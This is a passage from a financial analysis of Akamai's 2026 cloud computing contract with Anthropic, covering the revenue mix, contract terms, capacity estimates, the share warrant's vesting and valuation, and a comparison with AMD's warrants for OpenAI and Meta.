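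In the third quarter of 2026, Akamai was still mainly a security company. Lincoln gives its total revenue as $1.122 billion. Security revenue rose 9% from a year earlier to $622 million, while delivery and other cloud applications fell 3% to $391 million. Cloud infrastructure services (CIS) grew 34% to $109 million.

Until the start of 2026, Akamai reported delivery and cloud computing separately, with CIS as part of cloud computing. It now reports CIS on its own and combines delivery with the rest of cloud computing, which includes older products for storing files and directing traffic. In the table below, the combined figures for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the old reporting lines, and the 2024 CIS figure is calculated from the 39% growth that Akamai reported for 2025.

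| Revenue line | Third quarter 2024 | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $519 million (52%) | $568 million (54%) | $622 million (55%) |
| Delivery and other cloud applications | about $428 million (43%) | about $405 million (38%) | $391 million (35%) |
| Cloud Infrastructure Services | about $58 million (6%) | $81 million (8%) | $109 million (10%) |
| Total | $1,005 million | $1,055 million | $1,122 million |

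CIS revenue nearly doubled in two years. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, it rose by $28 million, while security revenue rose by $54 million and delivery revenue fell by $14 million. The decline in delivery revenue slowed during the year, from 7% in the first quarter to 6% in the second and 3% in the third.

The Anthropic agreement would change this mix substantially. It is expected to reach a run rate of $1.7 billion a year, more than the roughly $1.56 billion a year that delivery and other cloud applications bring in at the third-quarter rate.

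The cloud business also needs much more equipment. In November 2025, Akamai expected capital spending to be 20% of that year's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending was 41% of revenue, before the large purchases for Anthropic planned for the fourth quarter.

### Is Anthropic buying the distributed network?

Akamai describes the September agreement as a use of its distributed infrastructure, and Kelly quotes Leighton crediting the company's "expanding global footprint". Riley goes further, writing that the capacity will come from a network with thousands of points of presence. The Next Web had similarly argued of the May contract that Akamai's sites could run AI models closer to users than a large central data centre could.

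These descriptions mix up two kinds of site. A point of presence is a place where a CDN keeps servers to deliver content. Akamai has more than 4,300 of them in about 700 cities, or around six per city, according to its annual report. Many are small groups of servers inside an internet provider's building. The provider benefits from hosting them because a film stored there doesn't have to come in over its outside connections every time a subscriber watches it. Hosting Anthropic's servers would take up space and power without reducing the provider's traffic.

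The annual report lists Akamai's "core and distributed compute sites" separately from its points of presence. These sites include the 41 cloud data centres, where Akamai can install large numbers of servers in leased space. Akamai has more than a hundred points of presence for each of these data centres.

Small sites can run some programs for AI services, such as a WebAssembly function that checks a request or chooses which model should answer it. A coding agent's sandbox is much harder to fit on a delivery server, because it may need several gigabytes of memory and an image of similar size. DeepSeek put 30 TB of images in cloud storage. Storing a copy of them at each of 4,300 sites would take about 129,000 TB, compared with 1,230 TB for 41 data centres.

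Sudden bursts of requests, like those in Amazon's training runs, are another problem for small sites. A large data centre can absorb a burst with a small part of its capacity, but a small site would fill up and have to send the remaining requests elsewhere, losing the benefit of being small and nearby.

Akamai could afford to distribute the servers widely. If it divided its $5.5 billion of capital expenditure equally among 4,300 sites, each would get about $1.3 million, enough for dozens of servers. But Akamai would have to find power and cooling for them in thousands of places, and send technicians to each site when parts failed. The same sum divided among 41 data centres would be about $134 million each.

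Akamai's statements since September also suggest larger facilities. McGowan said the company has contracted for all the space and power it needs, which would make little sense if the servers were going into existing delivery sites. Akamai has also said that delays at other companies' data centres held up two earlier cloud contracts, so it already depends on leased buildings for this kind of work. Nordqvist, too, treats data centre capacity as something Akamai must obtain before it can serve Anthropic.

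Akamai has not published the number or location of these data centres. They could be a few big halls in the United States or dozens of smaller ones across several continents, since "distributed" could fairly describe either. Anthropic would have some reasons to prefer many smaller sites. A business customer may require its code and data to stay in its own country, and a fire or power failure at one site would stop only part of the service. It may also be easier to find a few megawatts in each of twenty buildings than the same total in one. CPU servers suit this arrangement because sandboxes on different servers seldom need to communicate, whereas the GPUs that train a large model exchange data constantly.

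The delivery network is probably a minor part of what Anthropic is paying for. Akamai's experience running servers in many places could matter more, and its connections to internet providers could too, since they would help agents that fetch a lot of web pages. But the simplest explanation for the deal is that Akamai was willing to buy billions of dollars' worth of CPU servers during a shortage and rent them to one customer for seven years.

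### Cloudflare and the large clouds

Shares in Cloudflare and the GPU cloud company CoreWeave also rose slightly on the news, Moadel reported (*Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal*, 2026). Investors seem to have thought that other companies might win similar business. Cloudflare is the closest comparison to Akamai because it also began by delivering and protecting websites.

Cloudflare's main computing product, Workers, runs small programs on the company's network. These programs share a running process instead of each having an operating system, so they start within milliseconds and use little memory. This suits agents that mostly call other online services. Since 2025, Cloudflare has also offered containers and a sandbox product for agents that need to install packages, compile code or run tests.

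Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell sandboxes for agents. Amazon's AgentCore, for example, gives each session its own microVM and includes ready-made tools for running code and operating a browser. A customer that already keeps its files and databases with one of these clouds can run its agents close to that data. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's AI chips to run Claude, so it could put sandboxes in the same data centres as some of its models.

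Customers mostly pay for these products by usage, and much of the products' value is in the software that starts, isolates and stops the sandboxes. Anthropic may not need that software. It already runs a coding agent on a large scale, and a developer with its own sandbox system can install it on plain rented servers, as DeepSeek does when it runs short of its own servers. Akamai competes with the large clouds for such customers mainly on price and on how soon it can provide servers.

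## What the contract commits each side to

Akamai must provide computing capacity that mostly did not exist when it signed, and Anthropic must pay for it for seven years. Akamai set out the main conditions in a Form 8-K, a report that US-listed companies file after major events. The conditions let Anthropic stop paying if Akamai fails to deliver the capacity or keep the service running.

### One master agreement, several project plans

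The deal consists of a master agreement and project plans. A master agreement usually contains the general rules, such as how the customer pays, who is liable for damage and what counts as a breach. A project plan is an order placed under those rules, with its own capacity, dates and prices. If the customer later wants more capacity, the companies can add a plan without renegotiating the rest. Nordqvist reports that the plans have initial terms of seven years, which suggests that the companies could extend them.

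Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026) reports that the first part of Anthropic's warrant vests when Anthropic makes its first payment under Project Plan 3. Nordqvist links the same part of the warrant to the $11.6 billion commitment, so Plan 3 must belong to that commitment and may be all of it.

Neither account gives the value of any plan or explains what Plans 1 and 2 are. They may cover the $1.8 billion contract of May 2026, if Anthropic was the customer. Or Akamai may have divided the $11.6 billion into three plans, perhaps by location or delivery date, and tied the warrant to the last.

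Anthropic can end a single plan after a serious outage, so the amount at risk depends on how the contract's value is divided among the plans. If Plan 3 contains the whole $11.6 billion, one such outage could put all of it at risk. With three equal plans, the same outage would endanger about $3.9 billion.

The $11.6 billion does not include the May contract. Akamai puts its 2026 cloud commitments at more than $14 billion, as Lincoln reports. If the new agreement had absorbed the May contract, the total would be only about $12.6 billion.

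### What Anthropic gets for a fixed price

Nordqvist describes the purchase as cloud capacity and related services. Akamai is buying equipment specifically for this order, so it almost certainly reserves the capacity for Anthropic around the clock. The related services probably include storage, network connections and support, such as monitoring the servers and replacing failed parts.

A customer with dedicated capacity normally pays whether or not it uses the machines. If Anthropic kept only half of the servers busy, each hour of useful work would cost twice as much as if all of them were busy. Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to move work to Akamai once the servers are running, even if another supplier has spare machines at a lower hourly price.

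Seven years is also a long time to fix the price of computing. If the market price of a given amount of CPU work fell by 10% a year, it would be 53% of the starting price in the seventh year, and the seven-year average would be about 75%. Anthropic would then pay a third more than a customer who bought the same computing one year at a time. If the market price rose by 10% a year instead, Anthropic would save about 26%.

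CPU prices have usually fallen over the long run, because each new generation of chips does more work for the money. But during the 2026 shortage, a customer buying year by year might not have found enough servers at a reasonable price. If Akamai doesn't have to replace the servers with newer ones during the term, Anthropic could still be using processors from 2027 in 2034.

### When Anthropic can leave

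According to Novaknown, Anthropic can terminate a project plan after a material outage under specified conditions. The master agreement also allows termination for an uncured material breach.

Availability is the share of time that a service works. In a 30-day month, a promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure, and 99.99% allows about 4 minutes. Cloud customers usually get a credit on their next bill for small shortfalls and can terminate the contract only for long or repeated failures. Neither Novaknown nor Nordqvist gives Akamai's threshold.

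The definition of an outage could matter as much as the number of minutes of downtime. If Akamai spreads the servers evenly over twenty sites and one loses power for a day, Anthropic still has 95% of its capacity. This might count as a minor problem if the contract measures availability across all sites, but as a material outage if it measures each site separately.

An uncured breach is a broken promise that a party doesn't fix within a set time after a formal warning. For example, Akamai might miss a delivery date by many months, or Anthropic might stop paying. Clauses like this generally protect both sides. Because of the warning period, a late delivery or missed payment doesn't immediately end the contract.

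Neither account mentions a right for Anthropic to end the contract simply because it no longer needs the CPUs. Anthropic probably has no such right, because it would make the word "commitment" almost meaningless.

An early termination would hurt Akamai badly. Akamai expects to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment, equal to 3.3 years of payments at the full rate, and must also pay for electricity, space and staff. If the whole commitment ended after two years of full service, Akamai would have received about $3.3 billion. It could rent the servers to other companies, since CPUs run almost any software, but its existing cloud business is so small that finding enough customers for them could take years.

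Termination would cause problems for Anthropic too, because it would need to find replacement servers and move its work to them, possibly during another shortage. After an outage, Anthropic would therefore probably threaten to terminate the contract to get better terms, and leave only if it had lost confidence in Akamai.

The available accounts describe no fixed penalties for late delivery. When two of Akamai's earlier cloud contracts ran late in 2026, the company said the delays would not trigger any, but its terms with Anthropic may differ.

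They also mention no prepayment. Lincoln reports that Akamai plans to fund its expansion through 2028 mainly with existing cash and operating cash flow, possibly adding some financing. That cash flow could include an advance from Anthropic, but a large one seems unlikely, because Akamai would have had good reason to mention it to investors worried about the cost of the equipment.

### If components become more expensive

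Akamai agreed to the contract before it had bought most of the parts, when memory prices were hard to predict. The contract therefore includes a pricing adjustment, which Lincoln says is meant to protect Akamai's margins if costs rise for components it has not yet ordered. Lincoln doesn't say who pays, but the adjustment can protect those margins only by raising the price Anthropic pays, so Anthropic must bear at least part of the cost increase.

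By early November, Akamai had secured about 70% of the components. If components made up all $5.5 billion of capital expenditure, the remaining 30% would cost $1.65 billion. This is an upper limit, because some of the money will go to other things. A 20% price rise on the remaining components would therefore add at most $330 million.

How much of this Anthropic would pay depends on what protecting Akamai's margin means. If Anthropic only covered the extra cost, its bill would rise by $330 million, or 2.8%. If Akamai also kept its capital spending at 47 cents per dollar of revenue, the bill would rise by about $700 million, or 6%. The contract may also include a cap, or a rule that the companies share the increase. It is unclear whether Anthropic pays less if components become cheaper.

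This arrangement could make a supplier careless about costs, since the customer pays for any delay in ordering. Akamai has still ordered early, probably because a late buyer in a shortage may get no parts. Each order also reduces what Anthropic might have to pay later.

As Lincoln describes it, the adjustment covers components but not the cost of running the servers. Unless other clauses cover them, Akamai would have to absorb any increases in wages or electricity prices over the seven years. It might also have to pay for replacement parts in the later years, when the servers fail more often.

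### From first service to the full rate

Akamai plans to start service in late 2027 and build up through 2028, after which it expects revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. That is consistent with the $11.6 billion commitment, which averages $1.66 billion a year over seven years.

The figures match so closely that the seven years probably don't include a slow build-up. If a single seven-year term began with the first servers and capacity then grew evenly for a year, Akamai would collect only 6.5 years' worth of full revenue. That would be 6.5 × $1.7 billion = $11.05 billion, about $550 million less than the contract's $11.6 billion. The simplest explanation is that each batch of servers has its own seven-year term, starting when Akamai delivers it. Payments would then decline gradually at the end as each batch's term expired.

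The table shows how this could work if deliveries began on 1 October 2027 and continued evenly until the end of 2028. These dates are assumptions, and Akamai has not published a yearly schedule.

| Year | Payments from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.04 billion |
| 2028 | $0.99 billion |
| 2029 to 2033 | $1.66 billion a year |
| 2034 | $1.62 billion |
| 2035 | $0.66 billion |
| Total | $11.6 billion |

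Akamai's forecast for 2027 suggests a faster start. In November the company predicted cloud infrastructure revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for the year, with 25% to 30% of it in the first half. That leaves about $770 million to $975 million for the second half.

The rest of the business doesn't seem large enough to produce this. At the third-quarter rate, cloud infrastructure brings in about $436 million a year. Akamai expects $2.2 billion a year from all its large 2026 contracts, including $1.7 billion from this agreement, so the others should eventually add about $500 million. Together, cloud infrastructure and the other contracts come to roughly $470 million per half-year. That total is too high, because some of the contracts had already started and their revenue is partly counted twice.

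The gap is therefore at least $300 million and could be more than $500 million. Smaller customers and contracts that Akamai still expects to sign may fill some of it. But the gap is hard to fill without substantial revenue from Anthropic before the end of 2027. For that to happen, either service would have to start somewhat earlier than "late 2027" implies or the first deliveries would have to be large. According to Lincoln, Leighton said that the forecast allows for possible further delays.

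### The further $9 billion

Anthropic may make three more purchases of $3 billion each, which would bring the total to $20.6 billion. Akamai rounds this down to about $20 billion.

Anthropic and Akamai would still have to agree on terms for the additional $9 billion, Telecompaper reports, so Akamai can refuse to sell if it doesn't like the price or can't find the equipment. Lincoln calls the $9 billion an option, which is misleading because the holder of an option can buy at an agreed price even if the seller would rather not sell.

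Each additional $3 billion that Anthropic orders entitles it to another part of the warrant. The companies could have negotiated additional orders without mentioning them in September, but they settled this reward in advance. Riley reports that the orders must come within the warrant's seven-year term, which would end in September 2033 if it began on the date of the warrant agreement.

If the additional $3 billion orders also ran for seven years, each would bring Akamai about $430 million a year. At the first commitment's ratio of spending to revenue, each would require about $1.4 billion of capital expenditure. McGowan said Akamai plans to have capacity for deals worth several hundred million dollars but is not planning for further multibillion-dollar ones. Akamai would therefore probably have to find new space, power and parts for each order, and wait a year or more for revenue.

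### How much computing the money buys

The number of processors is undisclosed, but the financial figures allow a rough estimate. A year has 8,760 hours, so $1.7 billion a year is about $194,000 an hour. Dividing this by a price per vCPU-hour gives the number of vCPUs that Anthropic could rent around the clock.

Public clouds have often charged small customers around 4 cents an hour for a vCPU with a few gigabytes of memory. This is a general figure, not Akamai's current list price. A customer spending billions of dollars should get a large discount, so the table starts at 4 cents and goes down to half a cent. It also divides the $5.5 billion of planned capital expenditure by the number of vCPUs to show how much Akamai could spend on each server, assuming large servers with 128 cores, or 256 vCPUs.

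| Price per vCPU-hour | vCPUs rented | Capital expenditure per vCPU | Capital expenditure per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 4.9 million | $1,130 | $290,000 |
| 2 cents | 9.7 million | $570 | $145,000 |
| 1 cent | 19.4 million | $280 | $73,000 |
| 0.5 cents | 38.8 million | $140 | $36,000 |

The small-customer price looks very unlikely because it implies a budget of $290,000 per server (last column). Before the memory shortage, a well-equipped CPU server of this size typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Memory has since become much more expensive, and the budget also has to cover storage and network equipment, but $290,000 would still be extraordinary. At 2 cents an hour, the budget per server is high but possible if the servers have a lot of memory, which sandboxes would need. The two lowest prices fit ordinary servers better.

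A reasonable range is therefore about 10 million to 40 million vCPUs. That is enough to reserve 2 vCPUs each for 5 million to 20 million sandboxes, or more if the sandboxes share processors. It is also roughly 160 to 650 times as many physical cores as in the DeepSeek unit that runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

The true number could be outside this range. Some of the $1.7 billion pays for support, storage and network traffic instead of processor time, which would lower the estimate. Akamai may also have chosen processors with many small, cheap cores, which would raise it. The amount of computing per vCPU also varies, since a core from 2027 may do far more work in an hour than one from 2020.

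## How the share warrant works

If Akamai's shares rise, Anthropic's warrant works like a discount on the computing, paid in stock instead of cash. It lasts seven years, probably until September 2033. Akamai had never before included a warrant in a cloud deal with a customer, according to Novaknown.

### The shares and the price

The warrant covers up to 387,051 shares of a new class, Series B non-voting convertible preferred stock. Each converts into 20 publicly traded common shares, so the warrant covers the equivalent of up to 7,741,020 common shares.

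*What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the warrant agreement in detail. The warrant lets Anthropic buy preferred shares at a fixed exercise price of $2,226.60 each. That is 20 times $111.33, the volume-weighted average price of Akamai's common stock over the 30 trading days before 18 September. Buying all 387,051 shares would cost Anthropic about $862 million.

The Reuters story on KSL gives $111.33 as the price of each Series B share, which mixes up the two kinds of stock. At that price, Anthropic could buy the whole stake for $43 million, a twentieth of the real cost.

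The 20-to-1 ratio may be due to a limit on how many preferred shares Akamai could issue. A one-to-one ratio would have needed 7.7 million preferred shares, but in June 2025 the company was authorised to issue only 5 million, and had set aside 700,000 of those as Series A (Akamai, 2025).

Most accounts round the warrant to 5% of Akamai's shares. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that it covers 5.38% of the common shares outstanding in Akamai's June-quarter report, which implies a total of about 143.9 million. Exercising the warrant would create new shares, so Anthropic would own 7.7 million of 151.6 million, or 5.1%.

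### A stake without votes

Series B shares seem to lack preferred stock's usual first claim on dividends or on the money left if a company closes down. Novaknown reports that holders receive dividends and liquidation proceeds as if they had converted their shares into common stock. If Akamai paid a dividend of $1 per common share, each Series B share would receive $20. If Akamai were liquidated, Anthropic and the common shareholders would share whatever remained after Akamai paid its lenders.

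These rights come with the preferred shares, not the warrant, so Anthropic would normally receive no dividends until it exercises the warrant and pays for the shares.

Anthropic can't convert the preferred shares into voting stock while it or a wholly owned subsidiary holds them. If it transfers them to anyone else, they convert automatically. This makes them easier to sell, because the buyer gets ordinary Akamai shares rather than a class of stock that isn't traded. The agreement restricts who can buy them. Cape Fear Advisors reports that one restriction depends on the definition of a competitor, which Akamai redacted in the public copy.

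Without voting rights, Anthropic can't help elect Akamai's directors or vote against a merger. Some of Akamai's other customers may compete with Anthropic and would not want it to have a say in how their supplier is run. The lack of voting rights probably also saves paperwork, because in the United States, investors who hold more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally have to file public ownership reports, and large purchases of voting shares can require advance notice to the antitrust authorities.

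The non-voting form does little to limit Anthropic's influence as a customer. Because it pays Akamai $1.7 billion a year, Anthropic can expect access to Akamai's chief executive whether or not it owns shares.

### How the warrant vests

Vesting is the point at which Anthropic can use part of the warrant because it has met a condition. There are four steps.

| Condition | Part of the warrant | Common-share equivalents | Approximate stake | Cost to exercise |
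|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payment under Project Plan 3 | 40% | 3,096,408 | 2% | $345 million |
| $3 billion of additional commitments | 20% | 1,548,204 | 1% | $172 million |
| $6 billion of additional commitments | 20% | 1,548,204 | 1% | $172 million |
| $9 billion of additional commitments | 20% | 1,548,204 | 1% | $172 million |
| Total | 100% | 7,741,020 | 5% | $862 million |

No warrant shares vested when the companies signed the agreement, and Anthropic will probably not owe a payment under Project Plan 3 until Akamai starts providing the service. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Plan 3 is one of two project plans that the companies signed on 18 September and that together make up the $11.6 billion commitment.

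The thresholds for the other 60% are cumulative. Anthropic could reach the first with one order of $3 billion or with several smaller ones. An order of $5 billion would vest one part and leave Anthropic $1 billion short of the next threshold.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the additional orders earn 516,068 common-share equivalents per billion dollars. That is almost twice the rate for the original commitment, which earns about 267,000 per billion.

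The number of shares is fixed, but the price of the additional computing is still open. If the shares Anthropic earned were worth 3% of an order, Akamai could recover their cost by asking for a price about 3% higher. A higher price would also help Anthropic reach the threshold with less computing, because the thresholds are in dollars. Anthropic would have to compare Akamai's price with other suppliers' prices to know whether the shares were really a bonus.

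### How Anthropic could lose the shares

The 40% part of the warrant vests once Anthropic makes a single payment, which could be a tiny fraction of the $11.6 billion. Section 2.04 of the agreement, as Cape Fear Advisors describes it, guards against Anthropic making that payment, keeping the right to 2% of Akamai and defaulting on the rest.

If Anthropic fails to pay the full amount due under one of the agreements, Akamai may take back the related part of the warrant, even if Anthropic has already exercised it. Common shares converted from the preferred stock are also cancelled, and Akamai pays nothing for them. No further part of the warrant can vest while a payment is missing. If an agreement ends before Anthropic reaches a threshold, Anthropic loses the unvested part.

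If Anthropic disputes a bill in good faith, Akamai can't take back the shares until the dispute is settled. Anthropic also gets written notice and time to pay, but the length of that period is redacted in the public copy of the agreement.

The rule could be hard to apply to shares that Anthropic has sold. These shares convert to common stock when they leave Anthropic's group, and an outside buyer would be unlikely to give them up for free. The agreement may require Anthropic to replace them or pay their value, but Cape Fear Advisors doesn't discuss this.

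The rule gives Anthropic a reason not to exercise early. Suppose it paid $345 million to exercise the first part of the warrant, the share price rose to $150 and Anthropic then defaulted. It could lose stock worth $464 million, for which it had paid $345 million. If it had not exercised the warrant, it would lose only the potential gain of about $120 million.

It also matters after the warrant expires. If deliveries follow the schedule assumed in the previous section, Anthropic will still owe more than $2 billion in September 2033. It could exercise the warrant then, but would have to continue paying for the computing to be sure of keeping the shares.

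If Anthropic ended a plan because of a long Akamai outage, it would no longer owe the plan's remaining payments. It would presumably keep whatever part of the warrant had vested, although Akamai's shares might not be worth much if the company had just lost its largest customer.

### What the warrant is worth

The simplest way to value the warrant is to ask what Anthropic would gain by exercising it at once:

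value = vested shares × (share price − $111.33)

At an illustrative share price of $150, the first part would be worth 3,096,408 × $38.67, or about $120 million, which is 1% of the $11.6 billion commitment. The price is realistic, since Reuters reported that Akamai's shares traded at $149.05 on 8 May, after the earlier contract was announced. At $150, each later part would be worth about $60 million, or 2% of the corresponding $3 billion order.

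If the share price is below $111.33, this formula gives zero, because Anthropic would not pay more than the market price. But a warrant with years left is still worth something, because the price could rise. Suppose the shares cost $111.33 today and are equally likely to be $60 higher or $60 lower when the warrant expires. Anthropic exercises if they are higher, gaining $60 per share, and otherwise lets the warrant expire and loses nothing. The average gain is $30 per share, even though exercising today would gain nothing.

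Waiting to exercise the warrant also lets Anthropic keep its money longer. At 4% interest, the $345 million needed to exercise the first part would earn nearly $14 million in a year.

The Black–Scholes formula is the standard way to combine these effects. For a share that pays no dividends, it is:

value = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

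S is the share price, K is the exercise price, r is the interest rate and T is the number of years left. σ is the volatility, which measures how much the share price tends to move in a year. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable (the bell curve) is below d. Roughly, the first half of the formula is today's value of the shares that the holder expects to receive, and the second half is today's value of the price it expects to pay for them.

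With a share price of $111.33, volatility of 40%, an interest rate of 4% and seven years left, N(d₁) is 0.786 and N(d₂) is 0.396. The exercise price, discounted over seven years, is $84.14. The formula gives a value of $87.54 − $33.29, or about $54 per share. This makes the first part worth about $168 million, or 1.4% of the commitment, and the full warrant about $420 million.

The table compares the two methods at different share prices.

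| Share price | First part, exercised at once | Full warrant, exercised at once | First part with seven years left (Black–Scholes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | $0 | $96 million |
| $111.33 | $0 | $0 | $168 million |
| $150 | $120 million | $299 million | $267 million |
| $200 | $275 million | $686 million | $404 million |

The result depends heavily on future volatility, which nobody can know in advance. With the share price at $111.33, the first part is worth $141 million at 30% volatility and $194 million at 50%. Akamai's recent history makes 40% look reasonable or even a little low. The shares closed at $77.51 on 14 May 2025 (Akamai, 2025) and nearly doubled over the following year, but the average that set the exercise price in September 2026 was 25% below the May peak.

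The warrant is probably worth somewhat less than the formula gives. Nothing vests if the deal ends before the first payment, Anthropic can lose the shares by failing to pay, and there are limits on who it can sell them to. The $420 million estimate for the full warrant is especially high because it assumes that Anthropic will order another $9 billion of computing.

The average that set the exercise price came from the weeks before the public knew about the contract, which gave Anthropic an advantage that the calculation at $111.33 leaves out. If the shares were trading near that average on 24 September, the 22% jump in extended trading took them to about $136. At that price, Anthropic would have gained about $76 million by exercising the first part, if that part had already vested.

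Jacob Bourne, the Emarketer analyst quoted by KSL, said the potential stake could be seen as "a vote of confidence" in demand for AI cloud computing. The warrant is weak evidence of that because, as far as the published terms show, Anthropic paid no separate price for it and does not have to exercise it. Its commitment to pay $11.6 billion is much stronger evidence of what it expects.

### What existing shareholders give up

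When a company issues new shares, each existing shareholder's portion of the company shrinks, which is called dilution. An investor who owns 1% of Akamai's common stock would own about 0.95% if Anthropic exercised the full warrant.

Existing shareholders would lose much less than 5% of the value of their shares, because Anthropic would pay for its shares. At $150 per share, Akamai's 143.9 million shares are worth about $21.6 billion. Adding Anthropic's $862 million brings the total to $22.4 billion, or $148.03 for each of the 151.6 million shares. Existing shareholders would lose about $2 per share, or 1.3%. At $200 per share, they would lose about 2.3%. If the price never rose above $111.33, Anthropic would have no reason to exercise the warrant, and there would be no dilution.

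Akamai could use the $862 million to buy back shares. At $150 each, it could buy about 5.7 million, so the total number of shares would rise by only 2 million. Companies assume the same kind of buyback when they calculate diluted earnings per share, a figure that takes into account shares they may have to issue later.

dpa-AFX's *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026) gives a third-quarter profit of $117.1 million, or $0.77 per share, which implies about 152 million shares. Adding the warrant's 7.7 million shares would have reduced earnings to $0.73 per share, or to $0.76 after a buyback at $150. But shares that depend on a future condition generally don't count until that condition is met, so the warrant should have little effect on earnings per share before Anthropic's first payment.

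The convertible notes that Akamai sold in May 2025 could lead to more new shares than the warrant. The notes, a form of debt that investors can exchange for stock, raised about $1.5 billion. Each $1,000 of notes converts into 10.7513 shares, or about $93 per share. If Akamai settled all of them in stock, it would have to issue at least 16 million shares, more than twice as many as under the warrant. Akamai also bought a hedge to offset some of that dilution.

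Shareholders also have to weigh dilution against the contract's effect on the share price. A rise from $111 to $136 would add about $3.5 billion to the value of the existing shares, more than eight times the $420 million estimate for the full warrant. But the rise reflects investors' hopes for the contract and could disappear if Akamai delivers late or earns less than expected.

Leighton called the warrant "a serious step" in an interview with Bloomberg, but said it "helps bring the companies together". It gives Anthropic some interest in Akamai's success, but Anthropic will still act mostly as a customer, not as a shareholder. If it could cut its $1.66 billion annual bill by 10% by bargaining harder, it would save $166 million a year, about as much as the whole first part of the warrant is worth.

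### How the warrant reduces revenue

US accounting rules normally treat shares given to a customer as a price reduction, unless the customer provides a separate product or service in return. If a supplier sells a machine for $100 and gives the buyer shares worth $2, it reports revenue of $98. The rule prevents companies from inflating their sales by paying customers in stock.

For a warrant like this one, the supplier estimates the fair value on the grant date and deducts it from revenue as it delivers the service. If the first part of the warrant is worth $168 million, Akamai would deduct an average of $24 million a year over seven years, lowering its average annual revenue from the contract from $1.66 billion to about $1.63 billion. The deduction would be smaller in the first year or so because Akamai would still be adding capacity. It would not reduce the cash Anthropic pays.

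The later parts are harder to account for because they depend on orders that Anthropic may never place. A supplier generally counts such shares only when it expects the customer to meet the condition. Akamai probably isn't counting them yet, since its forecast for 2028 includes none of the additional $9 billion. If Anthropic did place the orders, by the same estimate each part would reduce the revenue from a $3 billion order by about $84 million, or 2.8%.

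If Akamai accounts for the warrant as equity, it normally doesn't update the warrant's value when its share price changes. The reported cost can therefore be very different from the final one. If Akamai's shares were at $200 when the warrant expired, Anthropic would gain $275 million from the first part, but Akamai would have deducted only $168 million. At $80, Anthropic would gain nothing, and Akamai would still have deducted the $168 million.

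Akamai did not give a value for the warrant when it disclosed the terms in September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The $168 million is therefore an outside estimate, and Akamai's accountants may use a different volatility or share price. The choice makes little difference to revenue, since raising the assumed volatility from 30% to 50% would change the average deduction by less than $8 million a year.

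## How the warrant compares with other equity ties in AI computing

Akamai's warrant gives Anthropic far less than AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta, which can each buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent apiece. Other suppliers have bought shares in their AI customers, and some large companies have promised to pay a customer's bills if the customer can't. These deals put different people's money at risk, though critics often call them all circular.

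### Following the money

In July 2026, AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of GPUs and to invest up to $5 billion in the company (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). Chip makers measure large orders by the electricity the chips can draw. Anthropic could buy AMD's chips with the money AMD pays for its shares, so part of what AMD earns from Anthropic could be AMD's own money. For example, if a supplier invested $5 billion and the customer bought $20 billion of chips, the investment could pay for a quarter of the order, and the customer would have to find the other $15 billion. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic while renting computing capacity to it.

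A supplier that gives its customer a warrant pays no cash, but its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. Akamai's deal with Anthropic works this way, as do AMD's deals with OpenAI and Meta.

ABI Research contrasts AMD's warrants with Nvidia's deals, in which Nvidia took stakes in its customers. AMD now also takes stakes in its customers. It has invested in Anthropic and, according to *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026), committed $1 billion to a share offering by Meta in October 2026. AMD and Meta may each end up owning part of the other.

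With a payment guarantee, a third company promises to pay the supplier if the customer can't. In August 2025, for example, Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion that the cloud company Fluidstack would owe TeraWulf, a data centre owner, if Fluidstack fails to pay. In return, Google got the right to buy about 8% of TeraWulf. The guarantee helps TeraWulf borrow money for construction, because lenders trust Google more than they trust a young cloud company. Published accounts of the Akamai deal mention no guarantor, so Akamai depends on Anthropic's own ability to pay.

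### The Akamai and AMD warrants

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the OpenAI warrant, and AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the one for Meta, which has nearly the same terms.

| | Akamai–Anthropic | AMD–OpenAI | AMD–Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | September 2026 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Common shares covered | 7.7 million | 160 million | 160 million |
| Approximate stake | 5% | 8% | 8% |
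| Exercise price per common share | $111.33 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Cost of all the shares | $862 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Condition for the first part | First payment under a project plan | 1 gigawatt of GPUs delivered | 1 gigawatt of GPUs shipped |
| Purchases needed for all parts | $9 billion beyond the first $11.6 billion | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
| Highest share price target | None | $600 | $600 |
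| Votes after exercise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expires | 2033 | 2030 | 2031 |

OpenAI and Meta each committed to buy only the first gigawatt. To get all the shares, each has to buy five more and meet technical and commercial conditions, and AMD's share price has to pass a series of targets. Akamai published its full vesting schedule, but AMD removed OpenAI's detailed schedule from the public copy, so outsiders don't know how many shares each step earns or most of the price targets.

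AMD also ties its warrants more closely to delivery than Akamai does. OpenAI earns nothing until AMD has delivered a gigawatt of GPUs. Anthropic earns 40% of its warrant with a single payment, and the rest vests when it commits to buy more, possibly years before Akamai provides the service.

On the other hand, Akamai has better protection than AMD if its customer stops paying. If AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it, OpenAI loses the shares it can't yet buy but keeps the rest. Akamai can take back shares that Anthropic has already bought.

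AMD's customers would also get more influence. OpenAI and Meta would each hold about 8% of AMD's votes, which would probably place them among its largest shareholders. ABI Research argues that the deals give both companies more insight into AMD's future products and more say over those products. Anthropic's Akamai shares carry no votes as long as Anthropic holds them.

### One cent or the market price

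The exercise price affects what the customer receives the most. The table shows what Anthropic would gain by exercising the full Akamai warrant at once, at the actual exercise price and at AMD's one-cent price.

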